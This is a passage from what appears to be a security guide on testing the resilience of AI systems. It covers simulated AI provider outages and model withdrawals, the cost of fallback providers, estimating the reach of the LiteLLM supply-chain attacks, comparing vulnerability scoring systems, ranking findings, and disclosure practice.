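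On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error that kept some users out for 34 minutes, and it recorded more errors later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. The coding tool Cursor offers models from several companies, but it also had problems because Grok and Claude failed together, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

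Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. Grok and Claude may well have shared one, since SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" and Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre in Memphis (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). ITPro reports a theory from X users that people who had lost Grok and Claude rushed to ChatGPT. OpenAI's routing error doesn't support the idea that they overloaded it, but any backup that many firms have chosen could be overloaded in this way.

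### Cutting off each service in turn

Testers start with the outside addresses they saw the system contact when they mapped its dependencies. For each, they record what the service does for the product, what should replace it, and who can make the switch. They then cut off the services one at a time. The travel firm's scope allows this only on a replica, with a stand-in for the hosted model.

Blocking the connection at the firewall takes a minute, but it imitates only the simplest kind of failure. The stand-in should also be able to:

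- accept a request and never answer it, to see whether the application gives up or waits while other requests pile up behind it
- work and fail by turns, as Cloudflare's network did when it received a new file every five minutes, some good and some bad
- return an answer that looks valid but is wrong

AWS's support site had a problem of this last kind. The site moved to another region as designed. Its engineers had built it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

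The testers should also restart the application while each service is missing, because a program may run for days without a service that it needs only at start-up. They should also ask the person on call to log in and make the switch. AWS and Cloudflare customers had trouble signing in to the control panels during the outages, so a firm that planned to change its settings there might not have been able to.

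The travel firm's results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Service cut off | What stops | What gets worse without an alarm | Recovery once the service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Nothing | The firm's own smaller model takes the harder questions and gets 14% wrong instead of 5% | 2 minutes |
| Hosted safety filter | Nothing | Answers reach customers unfiltered | 1 minute |
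| Staff login service | Engineers can't open the gateway's settings | Nothing | 5 minutes |
| Model repository | Nothing until the inference engine restarts, then the whole assistant | Nothing | 40 minutes, to download the weights |

The missing filter is the worst result here, but a monitor that only checks whether the assistant answers would have recorded no problems. Cloudflare had a real failure like this. Customers on an older version of its software saw no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people.

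Red teams need to measure recovery time separately because work accumulates during an outage. Suppose the firm also uses AI to answer emails, and it receives 1,000 an hour and can answer 1,200. After a three-hour outage, 3,000 emails are waiting, and the firm needs 15 hours to clear them with its spare capacity of 200 an hour. A backlog can also cause a second outage, as happened to Cloudflare's control panel when the people who had been waiting all tried to log in.

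The team should also practise deciding to switch providers before it knows the cause of an outage. During Cloudflare's outage, its status page happened to fail too, although it runs on another company's systems, and some Cloudflare engineers suspected an attack.

### How much a second provider helps

Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, which is about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), which is less than an hour a year.

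Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that takes both down together. If p is the share of time each provider is down and c is the share in which the common cause strikes, then approximately

both down = c + (p − c)²

With p = 0.01 and c = 0.001, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is roughly eleven times the figure for independent providers, and the common cause accounts for more than 90% of it.

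| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Time with no provider | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 88 |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two, with a tenth of downtime in common | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| Three, with the same tenth in common | 0.10% | 8.8 |
| Two, with a twentieth in common | 0.06% | 5.2 |

Adding a third provider cuts downtime by less than an hour a year if the common cause affects it too. Halving the downtime from that cause cuts the total by more than four hours a year.

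These figures also assume that the switch always works. If it fails one time in five and the firm has to wait out the outage, the 0.11% rises to about 0.29%. An untested switch can therefore add more downtime than the common cause does, and it is much easier to fix.

The first common cause to look for is a cloud region or data centre that both providers use. The firm can ask each provider where it runs the model, though a provider with many sites may not give a useful answer. InfoQ (2025) reported that the AWS failure set off a debate about spreading systems over several regions. AWS's account partly supports the idea, since customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But some customers couldn't sign in to the control panel in those regions either, so two regions may share a login service.

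The gateway is easier to check because it belongs to the firm. If one copy of LiteLLM forwards requests to both providers, stopping it on the replica will cut off both. Network providers are harder to avoid. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all use Cloudflare for some purposes, according to IT Masters Mag's *Caída masiva de AI*, although Cloudflare said it was working normally on 3 September.

Two providers can also be subject to the same government.

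### Withdrawn models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, on a Friday, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the statement from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

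The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer. The model returned with a new safety classifier that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers therefore had to test Fable 5 again before going back to it.

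Few firms can have built much around a model that was three days old, so the suspension probably did less damage than its length suggests. The same order against a model that customers had used for a year would have done far more damage. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an older Claude model was an adequate fallback for many uses.

A fallback model from OpenAI would not have helped Cursor. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to withdraw all its models from the tool on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms, and that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Popular AI warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026)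 that this would not restore every function.

The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds its newest ones, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports. Customers who had waited were lucky, since they couldn't have known in October that they would keep access.

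Testers can run both cases as a paper exercise by giving the firm's engineers and lawyers an invented cutoff notice, once with no warning and once with eleven weeks, and asking for a plan and a completion date. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argues that ten weeks is enough to move a code editor to another model but not to requalify a system inside a regulated process. This is one company's opinion, but the exercise would show whether it holds for a particular firm. The lawyers should also check the firm's supplier contracts for change-of-ownership clauses, since Cursor's customers had no contract with OpenAI.

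### Why a customer can't go back

Most withdrawals are routine. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop accepting requests on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions were due to stop the same day. The customers had supplied the training examples, but the resulting models existed only on OpenAI's machines.

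A model's retirement is easy to notice when requests for it return an error, but harder to notice when the provider redirects them to a newer model. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 1 December 2026 as the date from which Google would automatically send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. An application that still uses the old name keeps running, but its answers, speed and costs change. Google published the change in advance, but a firm that didn't read the notice could have missed it.

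A firm that dislikes a new version of an open-source library can reinstall the old one from its own copy. It can't do this with a hosted model, because the provider decides which weights are used for the model name in the firm's requests. Some providers offer dated versions, which are safer than a general name, but they can retire those too. The provider can also change the filters around a model without changing its weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Cesarano and Monperrus add that most monitoring tracks delays and error rates, which may look normal while the answers get worse.

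The firm can detect many of these changes by asking the model the same 200 questions with known answers every day. Suppose the model normally has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. It will make 10 mistakes a day on average, and 20 or more only about once a year. If the firm sets its alarm at 20 and a change doubles the error rate to 10%, the alarm has about an even chance of going off on any given day and will almost certainly go off within a week. The questions must test refusals, output formats and tool calls, because a change may affect only those.

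To test the alarm, the testers can quietly connect the replica to a different model and see how long the firm takes to notice.

### What a fallback costs

The engineering work of adding a second provider usually costs more than the provider's fees. Engineers have to rewrite prompts, check that other programs can still read the output, and repeat every safety test, because the second model may follow instructions that the first one refuses. Even switching between models from the same company takes work. TecAdmin notes that OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input, and that another new OpenAI model rejects a setting that its sister models accept. The fallback also needs a quota large enough for all the traffic, and its provider will see customers' data.

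Much of this work has to be repeated whenever either provider changes its model. Sending a small share of everyday questions to the fallback helps reveal expired keys and changes in behaviour before an emergency, but those questions need the same monitoring as the rest.

Suppose each hour without the assistant costs the travel firm £200 in extra telephone calls. With the numbers above, a second provider would prevent about 78 of those hours a year, saving £15,600. If the firm has to repeat the tests four times a year at £3,000 each time, the net saving is £3,600 a year, before the cost of setting up the fallback.

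A plain web page with the cancellation terms and a telephone number costs almost nothing. If the page halves calls during an outage, the second provider saves only £7,800 a year, which is less than its tests cost. The firm should put up the page and do without the second model. A bank can't use a web page to replace a model that decides which payments to block, so it has a much stronger case for paying for a second model and its tests.

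## Deciding what to fix first

A single test may find a flaw in a web library, a publishing key that too many people can read, and a model provider with no substitute. The firm can't fix them all at once. Severity scores can rank some of them, but they don't measure how many systems a failure would affect, which is the main reason for testing shared components.

### Counting the systems a component reaches

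LiteLLM is a good case for comparing estimates of an attack's reach. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026, and several companies tried to measure the effects.

A download count measures how often computers fetched a file. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* uses PyPI's logs to count 46,996 downloads of the two malicious March versions. About 31% were of version 1.82.7, whose hidden code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server, so many of those copies may have done nothing. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even during installation with pip, Python's standard installer. FutureSearch treats the 23,142 pip installs of that version as 23,142 environments where the malware ran. It probably did in most, but an environment may be a build machine that exists for three minutes, and one firm can create dozens in an hour. Download counts can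 also understate the number of affected machines, because a firm may download a package once and copy it to hundreds.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version 1.107.0 in October, similar to the March figure. That version stayed on PyPI for an hour and three quarters, more than twice as long as the March versions. The download rate was therefore slower, perhaps because more users had pinned their versions by then, though the time of day could also explain it. PyPI's logs don't cover container images, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that infected images were available for more than two and a half hours, including under the label "latest". The October attack may therefore have reached more machines than the March one.

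Press figures for LiteLLM's monthly downloads are less useful. TechRadar's figure is about 900 times Infosecurity Magazine's. The tracking site Pepy showed 96,969,554 downloads over 30 days in late 2026, which confirms the larger figure. Even a correct total doesn't show how many users a package has. Starlette has 325 million downloads a week, according to InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026), but it clearly has far fewer operators.

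Estimating exposure from a package's popularity can also go wrong. In *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), SOCRadar reasons that, at roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, 40 minutes of exposure meant "hundreds of thousands of automated installs". But that rate gives only about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes across all versions, and the logs show half that many for the malicious versions.

An internet scan counts machines that respond to requests from the public internet. It can sometimes test for the flaw itself, which makes it better evidence of exposure than a download count. But it misses machines inside company networks, may count one firm many times, and may include decoys researchers set up to attract attackers.

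A dependency graph shows who could have received a bad version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the malicious March versions, mostly because their developers had set a minimum version but no maximum. The graph doesn't show whether anyone installed those packages that morning. FutureSearch's count also leaves out private applications and packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly.

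### What the stolen files show

The closest available counts of victims come from archives of stolen data, because these contain what attackers took. In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive from the March campaign. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), the archive held 433,909 files, and Hudson Rock traced 118,829 captures from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, published a similar list of more than 2,500 organisations.

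It is difficult to attribute the files to organisations. InfoStealers describes a capture that contained a SiriusXM email address but came from the servers of AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so the list must omit some victims. The Hacker News (2026) stresses that CloudSEK's totals are "not a victim count", and that even a high-confidence match shows only whose systems a file came from. CloudSEK wouldn't say whether any of the named organisations disputed their inclusion.

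CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file is roughly one run of a job, so a pipeline that runs 50 times a day could produce 50 files in a day. But CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* treated 434,000 files as 434,000 pipelines. The number of secrets is no better than the number of files as a measure of damage, since one row that SOCRadar examined had 3,459 secrets in six files.

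A larger problem with calling the 2,488 domains LiteLLM victims is that most of the archive seems to come from the earlier attack on Trivy. SOCRadar checked the dates in the records of 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them, or 95%, showed stolen data from before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after attackers published the malicious version of the Trivy scanner. The other 103 organisations first appear on or after 24 March, but that isn't a reliable count of LiteLLM victims either, because some of the earlier organisations may also have installed LiteLLM and the archive may be incomplete.

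Confirmed cases are far fewer. Mercor has said that the March versions of LiteLLM affected it. The Hacker News reports that the security company Checkmarx and a European Commission cloud account were victims of the Trivy stage. Martin reports that no organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from the October version, although Wiz saw attackers testing stolen cloud keys within hours. The true number of cases is probably much higher than the confirmed number, because companies have little reason to disclose breaches voluntarily.

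The PyPI log counts are reliable as download counts, and the 2,488 domains are reliable as a rough measure of the whole March campaign. The monthly totals show only that LiteLLM is very popular. A firm with a good dependency map doesn't need any of these figures to rank its own findings. It can count how many of its systems contain the component, then check how many of those an attacker could reach.

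### Four scoring systems

Red teams and their clients commonly use four systems to rank flaws.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What it omits for a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS, version 4.0 | How an attacker reaches the flaw, what the attack requires, and the harm it does | Severity from 0 to 10 | How many systems contain the flaw |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), version 4 | Details of the flaw, public attack code and records of past attacks | The chance that someone exploits the flaw in the next 30 days, with a percentile rank | How many systems one attack would affect |
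| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) | Evidence that attackers have used the flaw | Listed or not, with a deadline for US agencies | Flaws that nobody has yet caught attackers using |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), CISA's 2026 decision tree | Four answers about the flaw and the machine that contains it | A deadline for the repair | How many systems fail together |

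FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS and EPSS. CISA has kept the KEV list since 2021 and also worked on SSVC with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

EPSS and KEV cover only flaws with a CVE number. A publishing key that every developer can read and reliance on a single model provider don't have one. If a firm sorts its findings with a tool that uses EPSS or KEV, two of its most serious weaknesses may end up at the bottom of the list or be missing from it.

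### The dispute over Starlette's score

The official CVE record scores the Starlette flaw with CVSS version 3.1, which many records still use. The score comes from two calculations, the first of which, exploitability, multiplies a constant by values for four conditions. An attacker can reach Starlette over a network (0.85), and the attack is simple (0.77), requires no account (0.85) and requires no help from a victim (0.85).

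exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The second, impact, depends on the harm to confidentiality (what the attacker can read), integrity (what the attacker can change) and availability. The record lists the harm to confidentiality and integrity as low, worth 0.22 each, and the harm to availability as none.

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22)] = 2.51

The total is slightly over 6.40, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5. The dispute is only about the confidentiality and integrity ratings. If the scorer had rated both as high, worth 0.56 each, the impact would be 5.18 and the score 9.1, or "Critical".

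The low ratings make sense for Starlette by itself, because the library only gives an application a misleading address. The serious harm happens in applications that use that address to decide who gets access, so SecWest objects that the 6.5 rating "materially understates the downstream impact".

X41 D-Sec, whose auditor found the flaw, scored it with CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the flawed software separately from harm to other systems. X41 recorded no harm to Starlette and high harm to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems, for a score of 7. This describes the flaw better than the official record does. But a score of 7 counts as "High", so X41's advisory doesn't support SecWest's statement that the discoverers consider the flaw critical.

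Suppliers also disagree about how serious a flaw is. MITRE's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026) includes an entry from Red Hat, which sells products containing Starlette, that calls the flaw "Critical" but repeats the score of 6.5. Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* lists it as an ignored "Minor issue" in one old release of the Debian operating system, though the project issued security updates for newer ones. Both could be right about their own products. Red Hat's affected products include an inference server, where a stranger who gets past the login may reach a company's models.

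All of these ratings would be the same even if only three companies in the world used Starlette. CVSS lets a firm adjust the score for its own circumstances, for example by giving more weight to confidentiality, but it can't record that the same flaw is in 40 of the firm's systems.

### How the other scores changed

The code flaw stayed the same all summer, but three of the four systems changed their results.

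| Starlette flaw | Late May to early June 2026 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| EPSS | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| KEV | Not listed | Listed on 2 September |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No | Yes |
| Control gained over the flawed software | Partial | Partial |
| SSVC deadline, system open to the internet | 60 days | 3 days |
| SSVC deadline, system not open to the internet | Next system upgrade | 14 days |

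The early EPSS figure comes from Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-48710* and the later one from GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. Even at 2.1%, the flaw ranked above about 80% of all scored flaws, because attackers never use most of them. The forecast may still have been right. Out of 100 flaws with a score of 2.1%, attackers are expected to exploit about two within a month, and the Starlette flaw may have been one of them. But a firm that acted only on scores above 10% would have left this flaw unfixed until after the attacks.

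The KEV list is more certain, but it comes later because CISA adds a flaw only after attackers have used it. For instance, CISA added the campaign involving the malicious LiteLLM versions on 26 March, two days after PyPI had blocked them, which was too late to warn anyone about them. An unlisted flaw is not necessarily safe, since someone has to notice an attack and work out which flaw the attackers used before CISA can list it.

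The deadlines come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. A firm answers four questions:

- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can strangers reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Does the attack give total control of the flawed software, or only partial control?

The 16 combinations have deadlines ranging from three days to the next scheduled upgrade. In the most serious cases, the firm must also check whether an intruder has already broken in. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, makes the table binding on US civilian agencies, which must meet its deadlines from 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its own matching rules.

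If CISA had answered "yes" in May to whether the attack could be automated, that one answer would have cut the deadline for an exposed system from 60 days to 14. SecWest called the attack trivial because it needs only one malformed header. But CISA may have first answered "no" because an attacker also has to find applications that trust the rebuilt address.

The table also treats each flaw separately. Securin, which sells tools for ranking flaws, points out that two flaws that each qualify for a late deadline can together give an intruder complete control. For example, CISA rates the technical impact of the Starlette flaw as partial, but according to the KEV entry, attackers could combine it with the LiteLLM flaw that lets them run any command.

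The answers may also be missing. CISA's directive says the agency publishes three of the four answers for every CVE number, but VulnCheck, another company that sells vulnerability data, found them for only 45.8%. VulnCheck's count may include many old flaws that CISA never went back to, but agencies whose systems still have those flaws must answer the questions themselves.

Other versions of SSVC include harm to an organisation's work and to the public. CISA's 2026 tree leaves both out, which makes it quicker to use and easier to automate. It works well for deciding how fast to update one machine, but for a shared component it gives the same deadline to a firm with one exposed copy and a firm with 40.

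### A worked ranking

An invented company runs 50 AI systems, and its testers report five findings. In the table, probability is the chance that the finding leads to a compromise or an outage within a year if nobody fixes it. The last column is

probability × systems reached ÷ days of work

| Finding | Severity (CVSS) | Probability | Systems reached | Days of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
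| A. Flaw in one application | 9.8 | 20% | 1 | 5 | 0.04 |
| B. Flaw in a shared web framework | 7.0 | 20% | 40 | 4 | 2.0 |
| C. Exposed publishing key | None | 10% | 40 | 1 | 4.0 |
| D. Copied flaw in several programs | 8.8 | 10% | 12 | 6 | 0.2 |
| E. Sole model provider | None | 5% | 30 | 60 | 0.025 |

Sorting by severity puts A first, then D and B, and leaves out C and E. The new measure puts C first, then B, D, A and E. A's high severity score is accurate, since an attacker who used the flaw could do almost anything to that application, but it is only one of 50 applications.

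Dividing by repair days accounts for the time one finding stays open while the team fixes the other. The company would lose an average of 8 systems a year to B (0.2 × 40) and 4 to C. If the team fixes C first, C stays open for 1 day and B for 5. Multiplying each finding's yearly losses by its days open gives 4 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 44. If the team fixes B first, B stays open for 4 days and C for 5, which gives 8 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 52. Fixing C first gives the lower total, so it should go first even though B causes higher yearly losses.

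The same comparison works for any two findings, X and Y. If w is a finding's average yearly loss and d is the days of work it takes to fix, X should go before Y whenever w(X)/d(X) is larger than w(Y)/d(Y).

All five repairs take 76 days if one team does them one at a time. The company should expect to lose about 0.86 of a system over that period if the team works in order of severity, with the unscored findings last, and 0.48 if it uses the new measure. Most of the 0.48 comes from E, which takes 60 days and is last in both orders.

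The calculation assumes that every system is worth the same to the company, which is wrong if A's single application approves payments. The company can replace the number of systems with the total loss it would suffer if they failed. A's application would need to be worth 5 ordinary systems for A to rank equal with D, 50 to rank equal with B and 100 to rank equal with C. Managers may find it easier to say whether the payments system matters more than 50 chatbots than to give its value in pounds.

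It also treats the five findings as separate. If two flaws do harm only in combination, fixing either one prevents the harm, so the testers should enter them as one finding and use the quicker repair. If one repair takes ten days and the other takes one, the combined finding needs one day of work, which may move it close to the top.

### Large failures need an owner

E has the lowest result and would stay at the bottom for years, because most new findings take only a few days to repair and would keep going ahead of a 60-day project. Yet losing the provider in E would stop 30 of the company's 50 systems at once. The average of 1.5 systems a year does not show this, because it spreads a single loss of 30 systems over 20 years.

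The company should therefore name an owner for any finding that could stop or expose more than half of its systems, whatever its rank. Here, those are B, C and E. The owner needs the authority to spend money and a date for deciding whether to repair the weakness, reduce it or accept it. Accepting it can be reasonable, as it was for the travel firm that put up a web page instead of paying for a second model, but without an owner there is a danger that nobody will make the decision.

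An owner can also divide the work. If a simple fallback for the 10 most important systems would take 3 days, that part of E has a result of 0.05 × 10 ÷ 3, or 0.17, which is more than four times A's. The company can get some of the benefit next week and leave the full 60-day project for later.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows what can happen to a finding like C. In May, the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key, Martin reports, and in October an attacker used the key to get a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. Revoking a key usually takes much less than a day. Assigning an owner to confirm that the old key no longer worked would probably have prevented the attack.

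A finding in a shared library still needs an owner inside the company, even though nobody there controls the code. Starlette's maintainer wrote a patch but had no obligation to the library's users, as OSTIF and his own account, *CVE-2026-48710*, both acknowledge. The finding's owner has to watch for the patch, get it into all 40 systems, and have a plan in case it never comes.

### When the numbers are guesses

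The formula can mislead because its probabilities are rough opinions. Nobody knows whether the probability for C is 10% or 3%, but the result has a decimal point, and a manager may take it for a measurement. A team can also raise the estimated probability of its favourite finding until that finding comes first.

EPSS offers a starting point for flaws with a CVE number. If Starlette's September score of 2.1% applied to each of twelve 30-day periods, the chance of exploitation within a year would be 1 − 0.979¹², or about 22%. June's score of 0.4% would give about 5%. Neither figure measures the chance that attackers will succeed against this particular company, and the fourfold gap between them shows how uncertain a published forecast can be. C and E have no EPSS score.

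The company can check whether its decision depends on the guessed probabilities. If every estimate is off by the same factor, the order of fixes doesn't change. For errors that differ between findings, the next table shows the result when each probability is a third of the estimate and when it is three times the estimate.

| Finding | A third of the estimate | As estimated | Three times the estimate |
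|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.33 | 4.0 | 12 |
| B | 0.67 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

B's lowest result is above D's highest. B and C belong at the top as long as no probability is wrong by more than a factor of three. Even if an attack on A were certain, A's result would be only 0.2, a tenth of B's. It is less clear whether B or C should go first, since halving C's probability makes their results equal, but fixing both takes only five days.

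The order at the bottom is much less reliable. Tripling E's probability from 5% to 15% raises its result to 0.075, above A's. D and A can also change places. The estimates are too uncertain to determine whether A or E comes fourth, so the company shouldn't spend long debating it.

Reach can be wrong by more than a factor of three. In an earlier example, a firm found a vulnerable version of Starlette in 40 services, but an attacker could use the flaw in only seven. If the same proportion held for B, its result would fall from 2.0 to 0.35, close enough to D's 0.2 that errors in the probabilities could reverse their order. Spending an afternoon checking which of the 40 systems an attacker can reach would therefore improve the ranking more than revising the probability guesses.

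## Reporting, fixing and retesting

Once a firm has ranked its findings, it has to report each one to somebody who can repair it. That person is a colleague if the fault is in the firm's own settings, but usually someone the firm doesn't know if the fault is in a shared component. Several other people the firm doesn't know may also need to make repairs at the same time.

### Whom to tell first

Testers should first report a flaw to whoever can fix it for the most users. For the Starlette flaw, that was the library's maintainer. Testers should then notify projects that need a separate fix, such as vLLM, followed by operators and then the public.

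Telling everyone about a vulnerability at once would be quicker, but each extra recipient might leak it before a patch exists. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100.

A coordinator is an organisation that manages this process for the finder. CERT/CC, which helped to develop SSVC, has done so for decades. A typical case goes like this:

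1. The coordinator checks the report and looks for other products with the same flaw.
2. It finds a security contact at each supplier and brings them into a private discussion.
3. It arranges CVE numbers and works out which reports describe the same flaw.
4. The suppliers agree on a publication date.
5. On that date the coordinator publishes a notice with each supplier's status, including those that never replied.

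Matching reports that stem from the same flaw takes work. X41 D-Sec and nic-lovin each reported the Starlette flaw to its maintainer, and LiteLLM credits two other researchers, Le The Thang and Kim Ngoc Chung, with reporting the login bypass that the flaw caused in its gateway.

Deadlines are harder to get right. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after first contacting a supplier, whether or not a patch exists. If it had contacted Starlette's maintainer on the day X41 found the flaw, the deadline would have been 13 March 2026, ten weeks before the fix was actually released. That deadline might have produced a faster release, since a proposed patch had existed since 1 March, but it might also have given attackers ten weeks to exploit the flaw before a fix was released.

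Leaked keys need to be handled in a different order, because only someone with control of the account can revoke them. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that gave access to at least 60 private models. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, sent an automated alert to the xAI employee who had leaked the key. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to use the bug bounty programme, and a few hours later the repository containing the key disappeared from GitHub. The finder should ask for confirmation that the key has been revoked, because deleting the file does not disable it.

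With thousands of victims, even finding the owners is difficult. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), Hudson Rock has been using the archive from the March campaign to warn affected organisations, but it can't warn the owners of the unidentified files. The companies that issued the keys could help, since a cloud provider can look up which customer holds one of its keys.

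Warnings don't always lead to action. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said in August that some of the keys stolen in March still worked, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026). Affected organisations had publicly claimed to have replaced them all.

### When the first patch reveals the flaw

Anyone can compare an open-source program before and after a fix and work out what the flaw was. This matters most when the same flaw exists elsewhere.

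Starlette's new release protected every operator who installed it, although some projects also added their own fixes. LiteLLM fixed its login bypass in version 1.84.0, then strengthened the fix and added the extra changes to older versions it still supported. It updated its hosted service before publishing its advisory on 1 June.

The copied ZeroMQ flaw had no such central repair. Meta fixed its code in October 2024, and anybody who read the change could then search other inference engines for the same pattern. Three other projects took seven or eight months longer, and SGLang and Sarathi-Serve still had no complete fix when Oligo published its findings. Attackers had more than a year to use Meta's patch as a guide, though no one has shown that they did. Testers who find a flaw in code that looks copied should search for other copies before the first repair becomes public, then report them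 all on the same day.

One way to shorten the gap is to announce that a repair is coming without describing the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, began trialling this in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it names the supplier and product and gives the deadline. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a patch.

LiteLLM argues that AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack, so it now plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. It opened the registry on 12 November.

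Suppose 1,000 firms run the gateway, and 200 of them can get the patch from the private registry two weeks before its public release. If all 200 update in that time, 800 firms are exposed when the patch becomes public instead of 1,000, but those 800 have run vulnerable software for two extra weeks. An attacker might also get into the registry by posing as a customer. The head start is reasonable if nobody seems to be exploiting the flaw, but once attacks have begun, keeping the patch from the other 800 firms is very hard to justify.

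### More reports than maintainers can check

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports he received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and he blamed much of the rest on people submitting AI output they hadn't checked.

Accurate reports also take up maintainers' time. If each of the 271 AI-found vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 took three hours to check (an invented figure), a volunteer working five hours a week would need more than three years to check them all. Anthropic said in April 2026 that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Many maintainers had had little time to respond by then, but the figure suggests that repair has become the bottleneck.

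Projects with paid staff are also busy. In its update for July 2026, LiteLLM reported 38 security fixes and 317 other bug fixes, from all sources. The company limits its bug bounty to two serious categories, attacks on its supply chain and access to the gateway without a login. This limit gives people less reason to report minor faults, but the company may miss some that become serious in combination.

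In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from AI and technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. Anthropic announced a further $4 million for open-source security groups in April. If work costs $100 an hour and each flaw takes 13 hours to check, repair and release (both figures are invented for illustration), the $12.5 million would pay for 125,000 hours. That is enough to handle about 9,600 flaws, provided that none of the reports is false. The money is useful, but AI systems can keep producing reports after it runs out.

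A red team can reduce the burden on maintainers by sending a short reproduction of the flaw, a proposed patch and a test that shows whether the patch works. It should also offer to answer questions, because a maintainer who doesn't understand a patch would be right to refuse it.

### Remedies, from fastest to slowest

While the maintainer works on a patch, the firm can protect itself. The times below are rough estimates for a medium-sized firm.

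| Remedy | Time | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke and replace credentials | Minutes to hours | Stops an intruder who holds the old ones | Programs that still use them stop working |
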